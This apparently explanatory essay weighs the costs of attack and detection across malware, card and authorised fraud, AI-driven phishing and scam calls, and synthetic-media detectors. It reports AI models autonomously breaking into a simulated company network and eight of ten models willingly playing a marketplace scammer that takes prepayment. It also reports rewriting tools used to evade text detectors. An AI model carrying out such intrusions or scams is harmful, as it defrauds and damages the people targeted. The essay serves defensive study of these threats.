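| Parts of the detector in use | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 24.7% |
| All except timing | 73.9% | 21.5% |
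| Timing only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Model of normal events only | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Most of the detection came from one feature, the timing of the malware's actions. The model of normal events, which is central to the argument about matching many features, flagged the malware less often than it flagged harmless activity. In a further experiment, Luo found that the malware could get past the timing check without slowing down. This disproves a claim, still in the paper, that malware cannot match timing without losing function.

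The other features became useful when Luo added up unusual events over a longer period. The malware that had evaded the timing check produced about 32 such events, while normal activity would have produced nine or ten, a difference far too large to be chance. This result gives some support for measuring several features at once. But the test worked because the malware's commands differed from the machine's usual ones, and Luo accepts that a closer imitation would reduce the difference.

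Even 3.84% is nearly 4,000 times the false alarm rate that Axelsson thought a useful detector would need. On a machine that logs 10,000 harmless events a day (an invented figure), that rate would produce 384 false alarms. Luo got lower rates, between zero and 0.66%, on seven machines with more varied work, but tested only three simulated attacks for each type of machine. On public recordings of a staged intrusion, recall averaged 63% with no false alarms on the same day's harmless data. Recall fell to 22–42% where the intruders behaved most like ordinary users.

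Luo then let the malware adapt over four generations. A blocklist raised no alerts in 12 trials, so evading it required no changes. Behavioural detection eliminated all nine variants in the next round, but by the fourth generation one variant survived all three of its runs and completed its tasks undetected.

These experiments show that behavioural detection can be harder to evade than a blocklist, but that a program can still evade it after a few rounds of adaptation. They didn't measure what those rounds cost, so Luo's conclusion that self-evolving malware "loses before it trains" rests on economic reasoning about live testing. Luo thinks the costs favour the attacker in a contest between ever larger detectors and ever better malware, and recommends spending on limits to how malware spreads through a network, on decoys and on frequent updates.

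### What an infected machine cost

The services that Caballero and colleagues studied charged $100 to $180 per thousand installations in the most sought-after countries, often the US and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular ones, mostly in Asia. Each installation therefore cost between 0.7 and 18 cents. Twelve of the 20 most common malware families of the time used such services.

Customers paid only for completed installations, so these prices are costs per success and already reflect the attempts that antivirus programs stopped. They are not the full cost of breaking into a machine, because the services installed several customers' programs on the same machine and charged each customer.

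The prices are now about 15 years old. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) gives a later range of 10 cents to $1.50, but that range is for programs that insert advertisements or change browser settings. Most of that trade is separate from the malware trade, so the higher prices don't show that infecting a machine became more expensive.

At $75 an hour, 18 cents buys less than nine seconds of an analyst's time, so a defender who needs a person to look at every infected machine will spend far more per machine than the attacker did. Automatic detection reverses this for mass-market malware, because even a $3,000 analysis costs almost nothing per protected device.

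### Four thousand hard files

To decide whether an unfamiliar program is malicious, an expert may still have to *reverse engineer* it, working out what it does from the finished file alone. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an AI agent that does this work. The agent uses software tools to reconstruct the program's structure, examines its functions one by one and records the evidence for its verdict so that a person can check it.

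Microsoft tested the prototype on Windows drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. It caught 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Of the drivers it flagged, 98% were malicious. A second test used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for an expert. The prototype caught only 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious.

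Those three figures imply that about 55% of the hard files, or roughly 2,200, were malicious. Project Ire caught about 580 of them and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless files. That left about 3,350 files for people to examine, about half of them malicious, so the agent could reduce the analysts' work by at most a sixth.

The announcement includes neither the cost of running the agent nor the time an analyst takes, but the invented figures from earlier allow a rough estimate of the agent's value. If a manual review costs $150, avoiding 650 of them saves $97,500, or about $24 for each of the 4,000 files. The agent would have to cost less than that per file to save money overall. If Microsoft blocked every flagged file automatically and each wrongful block cost more than about $1,400, the losses would exceed the saving.

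If perhaps one in a thousand ordinary files is malicious, the agent's precision would fall from 89% to about 0.6%, so it belongs near the end of a cascade of detectors. The tests date from 2025, and newer language models would probably catch more malware.

### $168 to break into a network

AI models have also made some attacks cheaper. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike an earlier test network, this one had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed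 a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. Users of the public version would have to get past its safeguards first.

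The $168 is therefore the cost of attacking an undefended network. If a security team stopped nine attempts in ten, each success would cost $1,680, even if the attacker had the same head start. Defense costs far more. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock at $75 an hour costs $657,000 a year, as much as 3,900 median runs. But the analyst guards against every attack that year, and preventing a single million-dollar intrusion would justify the expense.

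Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen AI-assisted attacks increase outside the laboratory since September 2026, with lower costs for the attackers. The weaknesses they exploit are not new, so the centre still recommends the usual precautions. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, also by Martin, an official at the centre warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is the damage a false alarm can do. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake may lose a few dollars and try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a working server can halt the business it is supposed to protect.

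## Fraud: screening payments and stopping scams

A bank that screens payments knows more about its mistakes than a mail provider or an antivirus company does. Customers complain about payments they never made, so the bank eventually hears of most of the thefts it missed, and it knows the sum taken in each. It hears much less about scams in which a criminal persuades customers to send the money themselves, because some victims take years to realise what happened.

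Theft with a stolen card or password is called *unauthorised fraud*, while a transfer that a customer is tricked into making is called *authorised fraud*. In Britain, unauthorised fraud cost £703 million in 2025 and authorised fraud £576 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects figures from the country's banks.

### Scoring a card payment

When a customer pays by card, the bank that issued the card usually has less than a second to accept or refuse the payment. Its software checks the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device, the number of payments on the card in the past hour and other such features. A model trained on earlier payments, including those that customers later reported as fraud, combines these features into a risk score, often an estimate of the probability *p* that the payment is fraudulent.

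If a payment has probability p of being fraudulent, accepting it costs the bank p·L on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)·F, where L is again the loss from a miss and F is the cost of a wrong refusal. Refusing is therefore cheaper when p is above F/(F + L). The average loss in a British case of online, phone or mail-order card fraud is £132. If a wrong refusal costs £10 (an invented figure), the bank should refuse a £132 payment once the probability of fraud exceeds 7%. For a £1,000 purchase, the threshold falls to 1%.

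Instead of accepting or refusing a payment outright, the bank can ask the customer to confirm it or have an employee review it. Human review is harder to justify when thefts are smaller. If a review costs £4 (also invented) and the reviewer is always right, reviewing £132 payments is worth the cost only if at least one in 33 is fraudulent. A decade ago, when the average loss was £300, one in 75 would have been enough. Thieves have moved to smaller sums. Britain had 44% more cases of card fraud in 2025 than in 2018, but lost 11% less money to it.

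Card fraud took 0.057% of British card spending in 2025, the lowest share in ten years. Banks lost £595 million and stopped another £1.33 billion, so they stopped about 69% of attempted card fraud by value. The true figure may be lower than 69%, because a thief who fails and tries again can add to the stopped total several times.

Customers now do much of the checking. Since 2020, European Union rules have required *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments, which means two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. The EU's banking regulator, EBA (2025), found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require this step. In Cyprus, fraud made up 0.011% of the value of authenticated card payments in early 2025 and 0.037% of the value of unauthenticated payments, according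 to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026). Neither comparison is an experiment, so the gaps may have other causes. For example, payments to distant shops may be riskier anyway.

Authentication costs the bank little, but it takes customers' time. If confirming a payment takes ten seconds and an hour is worth €25, each confirmation takes 7 cents' worth of their time. The difference between the two Cypriot fraud rates amounts to only 1.3 cents on a €50 purchase and reaches 7 cents at about €270. EU rules let banks skip authentication for many online payments under €30, which is consistent with this calculation. But the difference probably understates the benefit of authentication, because thieves would try more often if nobody checked.

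### Wrongly refused customers

Companies that sell fraud-detection software often claim that wrongly declined payments cost more than fraud does. A widely repeated 2015 estimate from Javelin, a research firm that works for the payments industry, put wrongly declined card payments in the United States at $118 billion a year and card fraud at $9 billion.

These two sums are not comparable, because nobody loses the full price of a refused purchase. Many customers pay with another card. If a customer gives up, the shop still has the goods and loses only its profit. Refusals cost more than fraud only if more than 7.6% of the $118 billion was a real loss. For shops with a 20% profit margin, customers would have to abandon more than 38% of the refused purchases. Refusals could cost more than fraud, particularly if some customers never come back, but the $118 billion figure doesn't show that they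 do.

The claim also compares the cost of wrong refusals with the fraud that banks missed. Banks refuse payments to stop fraud, so that cost should be compared with the fraud they stopped. British card spending in 2025 was about £1.04 trillion. If banks wrongly refused 1% of that and 5% of the refused value was a real loss (both figures are invented), refusals would have cost £520 million, well below the £1.33 billion of fraud stopped. If banks wrongly refused 3%, the cost would have been £1.57 billion, more than the fraud stopped.

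UK Finance's report counts frauds and stopped frauds but not legitimate payments that banks refused, which banks themselves have trouble counting. A refused payment never goes through, so the bank can't wait to see whether the customer reports it as fraud. A bank could estimate how many refusals are wrong by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments, but it would have to pay for the thefts among them. It also has little reason to look, because it loses only a small fee when it refuses a legitimate payment, while the shop loses a sale.

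### Money-laundering alerts

Banks must also look for customers who are moving the proceeds of crime. Software flags unusual activity, an employee reads the account history behind each alert, and the bank reports to the authorities any cases that still look suspicious. The manual review makes this one of the most expensive kinds of screening.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks that together reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in 2017, so about 96% of the alerts led to no report. At the median bank, investigators followed up on 4% of reports. If that share held across all the banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The banks spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, or at most $150 per alert. The institute wants lighter rules, and its survey misses some of the reports' benefit because investigators can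 use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

Card fraud produces complaints that show banks where their scoring went wrong. Money laundering rarely does, since the customer is the launderer and the victims of the original crime don't know which bank holds the money. Banks therefore learn little about which alerts were worth raising, but they know that a miss can bring an enormous fine. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) notes that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $4.3 billion. Reviewing hundreds of useless alerts can be cheaper than risking such a fine.

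Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) compares the costs and results worldwide. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), he estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, over a hundred times the amount recovered. These figures are rough, and Pol's abstract describes the data as "poorly validated".

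Critics usually reply that Pol counts only recovered money and leaves out deterrence. If the rules prevented $300 billion of harm a year, a tenth of criminal income on his figures, they would pay for themselves without recovering anything. But in a 2025 review of the evidence, summarised by the Global Anticorruption Blog, Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter found no sign that laundering had declined or become harder or more expensive. They did find that banks' reports help investigators build cases against drug traffickers and other criminals, a benefit that Pol's ratio also omits. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), Judge and Kashyap also call the system expensive and apparently "far from effective", but accept that its effects are hard to measure.

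### Why some scams are implausible on purpose

Scammers have to screen people too. In an *advance-fee scam*, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a large one that never arrives. Many of these emails claim to come from a Nigerian official with a fortune to move abroad, a story most people immediately recognise as a scam. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley of Microsoft argued that such a recognisable story makes the scam more profitable.

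Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but somebody has to answer the replies, often for weeks. People who reply but never pay are the scammer's false positives, and they can easily outnumber the few victims. If a victim brings in G and a wasted conversation costs C, pursuing everyone who replies is profitable only if the fraction who become victims is greater than C/(G + C). An absurd story discourages sceptics from replying, so the scammer spends no time on them.

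In an invented example, a million people receive the email, 100 of them would eventually pay $2,000 each, and every wasted conversation costs $20.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who reply | 90 | 60 |
| Other people who reply | 20,000 | 500 |
| Money from victims | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of wasted conversations | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | –$220,000 | +$110,000 |

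With the absurd story, the scammer loses a third of the victims but avoids almost all the wasted work. A bank makes the same choice when it accepts lower recall in return for fewer false alarms.

Herley models what would be profitable, which doesn't show that scammers reason this way. They may simply copy stories that worked for others. The evidence that they screen people is stronger. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia that run romance scams, most of them trafficking survivors who had been forced to write the messages. The workers asked new contacts about their job, family and investments, and dropped anyone who had little money, answered rarely or kept raising doubts. They did this in conversation rather than by opening with an absurd story.

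### Phishing emails written by AI

Language models reduce the cost of writing to people and talking to them. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured the effect on *spear phishing*, which uses emails tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people around universities and divided them into four groups. In the group that received emails an AI system had researched, written and sent without help, 54% clicked on the link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for emails by human experts, and 56% when a person corrected the AI system's work.

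An automated email cost about 5 cents, or 9 cents per click. Doing the same research and writing by hand took the researchers 34 minutes per recipient. Few clicks lead to a payment, so the team assumed a rate of 2.35%, a figure from legitimate online marketing, and an average payment of $136. At that rate, the computing and sending costs come to about $4 per payment.

The team calculates that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but it exaggerates the saving by counting half an hour of the human experts' time for every email. The experts wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in their group, which took about a minute per person, and it had the same success rate as the personalised emails. The team expects one email to do worse with a larger and more varied group, which is reasonable, but didn't test this.

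The click rates are also uncertain. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate behind the 54% could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them readier to click. Heiding and Reuters later sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked, according to Carrier Management (2025). Four of the nine emails drew no clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated targeted AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the study measured only their opinions.

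Models can also screen for such emails. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to rate 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It caught 97% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since a detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would still clear all 18 about one time in twenty.

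### Scam conversations run by AI

A scam email needs only a click from the victim, but most scams need a conversation, and that labour has long limited how many people a scammer can pursue. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a system that makes scam phone calls without human help. Each of the 240 participants played the secretary of an invented company and received three calls, one of them a scam. In the scam call, 52% gave away confidential information, such as a password. The share was 77% among people who had received no warning and 33% among those given the strongest warnings. Since the secrets were fictional, the participants had less reason to guard them than a real secretary would.

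Each AI scam call cost 39 cents, or about 75 cents per success, and nearly three-quarters of the cost was for generating the voice. The calls lasted 109 seconds on average. A human caller earning $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, would have cost 17 cents for the same time. So in 2024, AI was not yet cheaper than poorly paid labour for this work, unless the human callers spent more than half their time waiting.

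Romance scams take much longer, since the scammer builds trust over weeks before mentioning an investment. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without telling them that either was a machine. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the humans 18% (about four). The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

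The interviews are more informative about cost. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the early stages, finding victims and gaining their trust, almost entirely by text. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that their compounds used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve the wording and draft replies. None of the compounds they described was fully automated, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Senior staff also kept the final stage, in which the victim invests, for themselves. Standard content filters detected none of the romance-scam conversations, because a friendly chat contains nothing to flag until somebody asks for money.

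Short scams look much cheaper to automate. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a common second-hand marketplace scam, in which the item is free but the buyer must prepay for delivery. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61%). Simulating both buyer and seller cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment.

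The same model played both the seller and the buyer in those conversations, and the buyer had instructions to want the item and to pay once certain conditions were met. The 61% therefore measures how willing the models were to run the scam, not how many people would fall for it. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, but Grok 4.7 refused every time and Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment only on delivery. A scammer needs only one willing model, so a refusal by one company's model protects few people while others comply.

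The cost figure is more useful than the success rate. If a victim pays $35 in advance, one success in about 2,300 conversations covers the cost of the conversations. A person in a low-wage country who spent five minutes on each conversation would cost about 46 cents per conversation and need one success in 77. Squire leaves out the cost of marketplace and payment accounts, which would probably become the scammer's main expense.

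Scammers also have less reason to tell absurd stories when conversations are cheaper. In the example above, the plausible story becomes more profitable than the absurd one once a wasted conversation costs less than about $3. If Herley is right, scammers who use AI should start telling more plausible stories, and the public will lose one of the easiest ways to recognize a scam.

It also weakens *scambaiting*, in which volunteers pose as victims to waste a scammer's time, because a scammer loses little when the wasted time is a model's. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) suggests using decoys to identify scammers' bank accounts so that banks can close them. A scammer who trusts a decoy reveals the account meant to receive the money and needs a new one once it is closed, whereas a scammer who mistakes a real victim for a decoy loses only one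 payment. In the paper's simulations, scams become unprofitable when decoys make up a large enough share of scammers' contacts. The result depends on the assumed costs and detection rates, and nobody has tested it at that scale. But it fits the history of email spam, where spammers also found it harder to replace their means of collecting money than their means of sending messages.

Nobody knows how much fraud already involves AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the FBI's figures for 2025 include about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mention AI, with losses of $632 million. That is about 7% of all investment-fraud losses in the FBI's figures. The true share could be much higher, because victims often cannot tell whether they were talking to a machine.

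### Who pays when a scam succeeds

Risk scores work less well against scams than against stolen cards, because in a scam the real customer makes the payment, on the usual device and with the correct password. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, so the larger ones that follow stand out less.

One defence, *confirmation of payee*, checks whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. It costs very little per payment and helps when a criminal impersonates someone else, for example by sending a house buyer false bank details for the solicitor. It helps much less when the victim knows the account holder's name but believes a lie about what the money is for. Losses in Britain have shifted towards this second kind of scam. Scams that divert a payment from its intended recipient fell from over half of authorised fraud losses in 2020 to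 just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to dishonest sellers, investment schemes, false romances and advance-fee scams rose by 35% in 2025 alone, to £437 million.

Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This gives the bank time to talk to the customer, but it also holds up legitimate payments, and a buyer can lose a house if the deposit arrives late. The average authorised fraud is about £2,300, compared with £132 for an online card fraud, so human review is easier to justify for authorised payments. If a conversation costs £4 and persuades one victim in four to cancel (both invented figures), the conversations save more than they cost when at least one in 145 of the delayed payments is a scam.

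A similar scheme already operates in bank branches, where staff who suspect a scam call the police. In 2025 they made 12,034 emergency calls and prevented losses of £58.8 million, according to UK Finance. That is about £4,900 per call, probably enough to cover the cost of staff and police time. The scheme works only for customers who visit a branch.

The largest change is that, since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use, which the sending bank cannot inspect. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* explains that the refund rule does not cover payments abroad.

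Banks refunded 88% of the losses that the rule covered in its first year. Computer Weekly reports that those refunds totalled £173 million, which implies that the rule covered about £197 million of losses. That is a third of the £576 million lost to authorised fraud in 2025. Banks apparently refunded many other victims too, because City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports total refunds of £354 million, or 61% of losses. In the European Economic Area, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, according to the EBA.

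Refunds transfer a loss to whoever pays them, so they reduce fraud only if the payer can prevent it. British losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025, the first full year of the rule. They might have risen more without it, and some of the scams began years earlier, so one year is not a fair test. UK Finance argues that banks should not bear the whole cost, because 66% of cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text message. The argument is a good one, although UK Finance's members would save money if technology companies paid a share. In a marketplace scam like Squire's, the bank sees only a small payment to a named person, while the marketplace can see the advertisement, the seller's history and often the whole conversation. When UK Finance shared its intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

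## Synthetic media: the price of making and of verifying images, audio and text

*Synthetic media* are images, audio, video and text that AI has generated or altered. Scammers use them to invent goods, faces and voices, but most synthetic media deceive nobody, because people use the same tools for advertisements, illustrations and office letters. Software can estimate in seconds whether AI made an item, but judging whether the item gives a false impression usually takes a person. The two answers can differ, since a generated picture can illustrate a true story and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption.

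### Prices in December 2026

Google charges 3.4 cents to generate an image of about a million pixels and about 10 cents per second of video, so a ten-second clip costs about a dollar. Older open models cost 0.3 cents per image, according to Hive's *Pricing*. ElevenLabs, which specialises in voices, charges 8 cents for a minute of speech, or 4 cents with a faster model (*Flexible pricing for your needs*). Imitating a particular person adds little to the cost, since an older ElevenLabs list, *API Pricing*, includes instant voice cloning in a $5-a-month plan. For text, OpenAI charges from 50 cents to $50 per million *tokens*, the word fragments that language models produce. A 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens, so it costs between 0.03 and 3.3 cents, plus the cost of any reasoning the model does before it writes.

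Detection companies also charge by the item. Resemble AI charges occasional users 3.5 cents per image, 3.5 cents per second of audio and 7 cents per second of video, and subscribers less than half as much. AI or Not's *AI Detection Pricing* lists 6,600 images, 13,300 seconds of video or 20 million words for $100. Pangram, which detects AI-written text, used to charge 5 cents per 1,000 words, according to Pangram's *Pricing*. Its newest detector costs 5 cents per 100 words, The Decoder reports.

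| Item | Cost to generate | Cost of an automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.3–3.4 cents | 1.5–3.5 cents |
| One minute of cloned speech | 4–8 cents | 90 cents–$2.10 |
| Ten-second video | $1.00 | 7.5–70 cents |
| 500-word page | 0.03–3.3 cents | 0.25–25 cents |

At list prices, checking a video costs less than making one, but checking speech costs at least 11 times as much as generating it. Images and text fall in between, and whether checking them costs less than generating them depends on which generator and detector are compared. List prices include the sellers' profit, so analysing a minute of sound probably doesn't take 11 times as much computation as producing it, and a large platform that ran its own detector would pay less.

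If one image in 1,000 is a deceptive fake, checking all 1,000 at 1.5 cents each costs $15, over 400 times what the fake cost to make. A detector also flags harmless AI images. If 100 of the 1,000 images are synthetic, a perfect detector would flag all 100, and someone would still have to find the deceptive one.

Human checking is far more expensive. *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* (Hassan et al., 2015) reported that a professional fact-checker needs about a day to research and write up a typical claim. At $40 an hour (an invented wage), an eight-hour day costs $320. A forensic analyst who spent three hours on a recording at $75 an hour (also invented) would cost $225.

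### Setting a limit on false accusations

Text detectors are usually used to check whether a student, reviewer or job applicant did the writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and a free one, RoBERTa, in the University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had each of four language models write a passage matching every human one in content and length.

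A detector gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold above which a passage counts as AI-written. The results below use a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four language models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% |

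RoBERTa misses few AI passages because it flags nearly everything. The other three detectors are harder to rank, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing from each, and adjusting a threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. To compare them, Jabarian and Imas propose a *policy cap*, the largest share of human passages that the user will allow a detector to flag wrongly, say 0.5%. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how many AI passages each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap without losing accuracy. Even under a cap of 0.01%, it missed only about 1% of the text from most of the models.

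The sample is too small to support a cap that strict. One wrong flag among 1,992 passages is 0.05%, so meeting a cap of 0.01% only means that the detector wrongly flagged none of them. A detector with a real false positive rate of 0.15% would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same. Half of the human passages also come from novels published before 2000, which are probably easier to tell from AI text than a student's essay is. Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. Newer detectors may do much better on such essays, but testing them on old novels doesn't measure that.

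Pangram reports that its newest detector wrongly flags 0.0041% of human-written documents, or one in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI-generated ones. *Pangram 4 alternatives*, a blog post by the software vendor eesel, notes that these figures apply to long English texts. The miss rate is 5.3% in Urdu, and Pangram advises against using the detector on texts of under 50 words, which include many scam messages. Short texts were also harder to classify in the Chicago tests, where Pangram wrongly flagged 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews of under 50 words and GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.3%.

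The cost of false accusations can justify an expensive detector. Suppose a university screens 100,000 honest essays of 1,000 words each, and every accusation leads to a hearing that costs $150 in staff time (an invented figure). GPTZero's error rate in the Chicago tests would lead to about 710 hearings, costing $106,500. If Pangram's new detector is as accurate as the company says, it would lead to four hearings, costing $600. The university would pay Pangram $50,000 for the screening, ten times the old price, but would still spend less overall. The harm to wrongly accused students would add to the difference.

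Some students run AI text through a *humanizer*, a program that rewrites it to look human-written. When Jabarian and Imas applied one to all their AI passages, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Such results can go out of date quickly because detection companies can change their products without notice, as Epoch AI observes, and so can the makers of humanizers.

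### Can text detection last?

Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), argued that every detector must eventually fail as language models get better at imitating people. Their argument uses the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine text, which is the largest difference any test can achieve between the share of machine texts it flags and the share of human texts it flags. TV is 1 if some test separates the two perfectly and 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical.

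It follows directly that no detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that keeps to a 0.5% cap on false accusations can catch at most 10.5% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues express the limit through the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one:

**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

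At a distance of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and spending more on the detector cannot raise that limit.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a checker often has more than one sample from the same source. Suppose the distance between human and machine text is 0.1 for a single sentence, and a test exists that flags machine sentences 10 percentage points more often than human ones. The test is nearly useless on one sentence but can work on many, just as repeated tosses can show that a coin is slightly biased. The checker counts the flagged sentences and sets the threshold halfway between the counts expected from a person and from a machine. If the *n* sentences are independent and the distance is δ, the probability of each kind of error is at most exp(−nδ²/2). With 1,000 sentences and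 a distance of 0.1, that is at most 0.7%.

The number of sentences needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. If the distance shrinks to 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100,000 sentences, about the number in a dozen or more long novels. Sentences in a real document also depend on one another, so each adds less information than an independent one would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples, which require more text.

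Both results are correct, but they apply to different situations. A social network can pool thousands of posts from one account, so it may be able to tell that the account is automated long after single posts have become impossible to classify. A teacher with one essay, or a bank customer with one message, cannot pool samples. The reply also shows only that a good test exists and does not provide one.

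For now the distance is large. Pangram detected at least 97% of the AI passages in the Chicago tests without flagging any human ones, so the distance for such passages is around 0.97 or more. However, the output of the models tested was not strongly geared toward passing as human, and their developers have had little reason to train them for that.

### Images, sound and video

Image and video detectors have repeatedly done well on familiar fakes and badly on new ones. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, offered $1 million in prizes for software to detect face-swapped videos. More than 2,000 participants trained detectors on over 100,000 clips of paid actors. The best entry scored about 83% on the public test. The winner scored 65% on clips that Facebook had kept secret, some from the internet, where guessing would have scored about 50%.

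Chandra and colleagues found a similar gap in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which tested detectors on fakes that people came across on social media in 2024. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than forensic analysts.

*Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a benchmark from the software company Succinct Labs, tested seven commercial detectors on pictures that could support a fraudulent claim, such as receipts, damaged cars and parcels on doorsteps. The team collected 1,563 genuine images and had five recent generators each produce synthetic counterparts. The three best detectors caught 98%, 90% and 90% of the synthetic images, with fairly few false alarms. Others had little or no predictive value. The images hardest to detect came from two generators,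 made by Google and xAI, and the seven detectors caught only about 54% of them on average.

The team then altered images from those two generators in simple ways available to anyone with basic photo-editing software. The three best detectors caught only 36%, 11% and 13% of them. Resemble AI's detection rate fell from 90% to 11%. At its price of 3.5 cents per check, and with one fake in 1,000 images, the cost of catching a fake rises from $39 to $318. For somebody who pays 3.4 cents to generate an image, the cost per undetected fake falls from 34 cents to less than 4 cents.

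Succinct Labs concludes that cryptographic records of origin are a better solution than detectors, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it develops cryptographic software. It did register its main hypothesis in advance and publish its data. Detection companies can train on altered images, which should recover some of the lost accuracy until someone finds an alteration they haven't covered.

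### Unaided people

Most people are poor at recognising synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers with over 86,000 participants. Average accuracy was about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Participants did best on audio, at 62%, and worst on text, at 52%. They knew they were being tested, whereas people scrolling through a news feed have less reason to look closely.

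Practice appears to help people a great deal in recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use ChatGPT for writing to judge whether each of 300 articles was written by AI, as half of them were. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong on only one article. If each reader takes five minutes per article and earns $25 an hour (both invented figures), five readers cost about $10 per article, 40 times Pangram's price for a page. A university could afford this for the few essays its software flags, but not for every essay students submit.

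The people who are best at detecting fake images and recordings usually rely on evidence from outside the file. A journalist can call the person in the video, compare the buildings with a map or ask for the original recording. These methods work however realistic the fake is, but they are why a fact-check takes hours.

### Marking at the source

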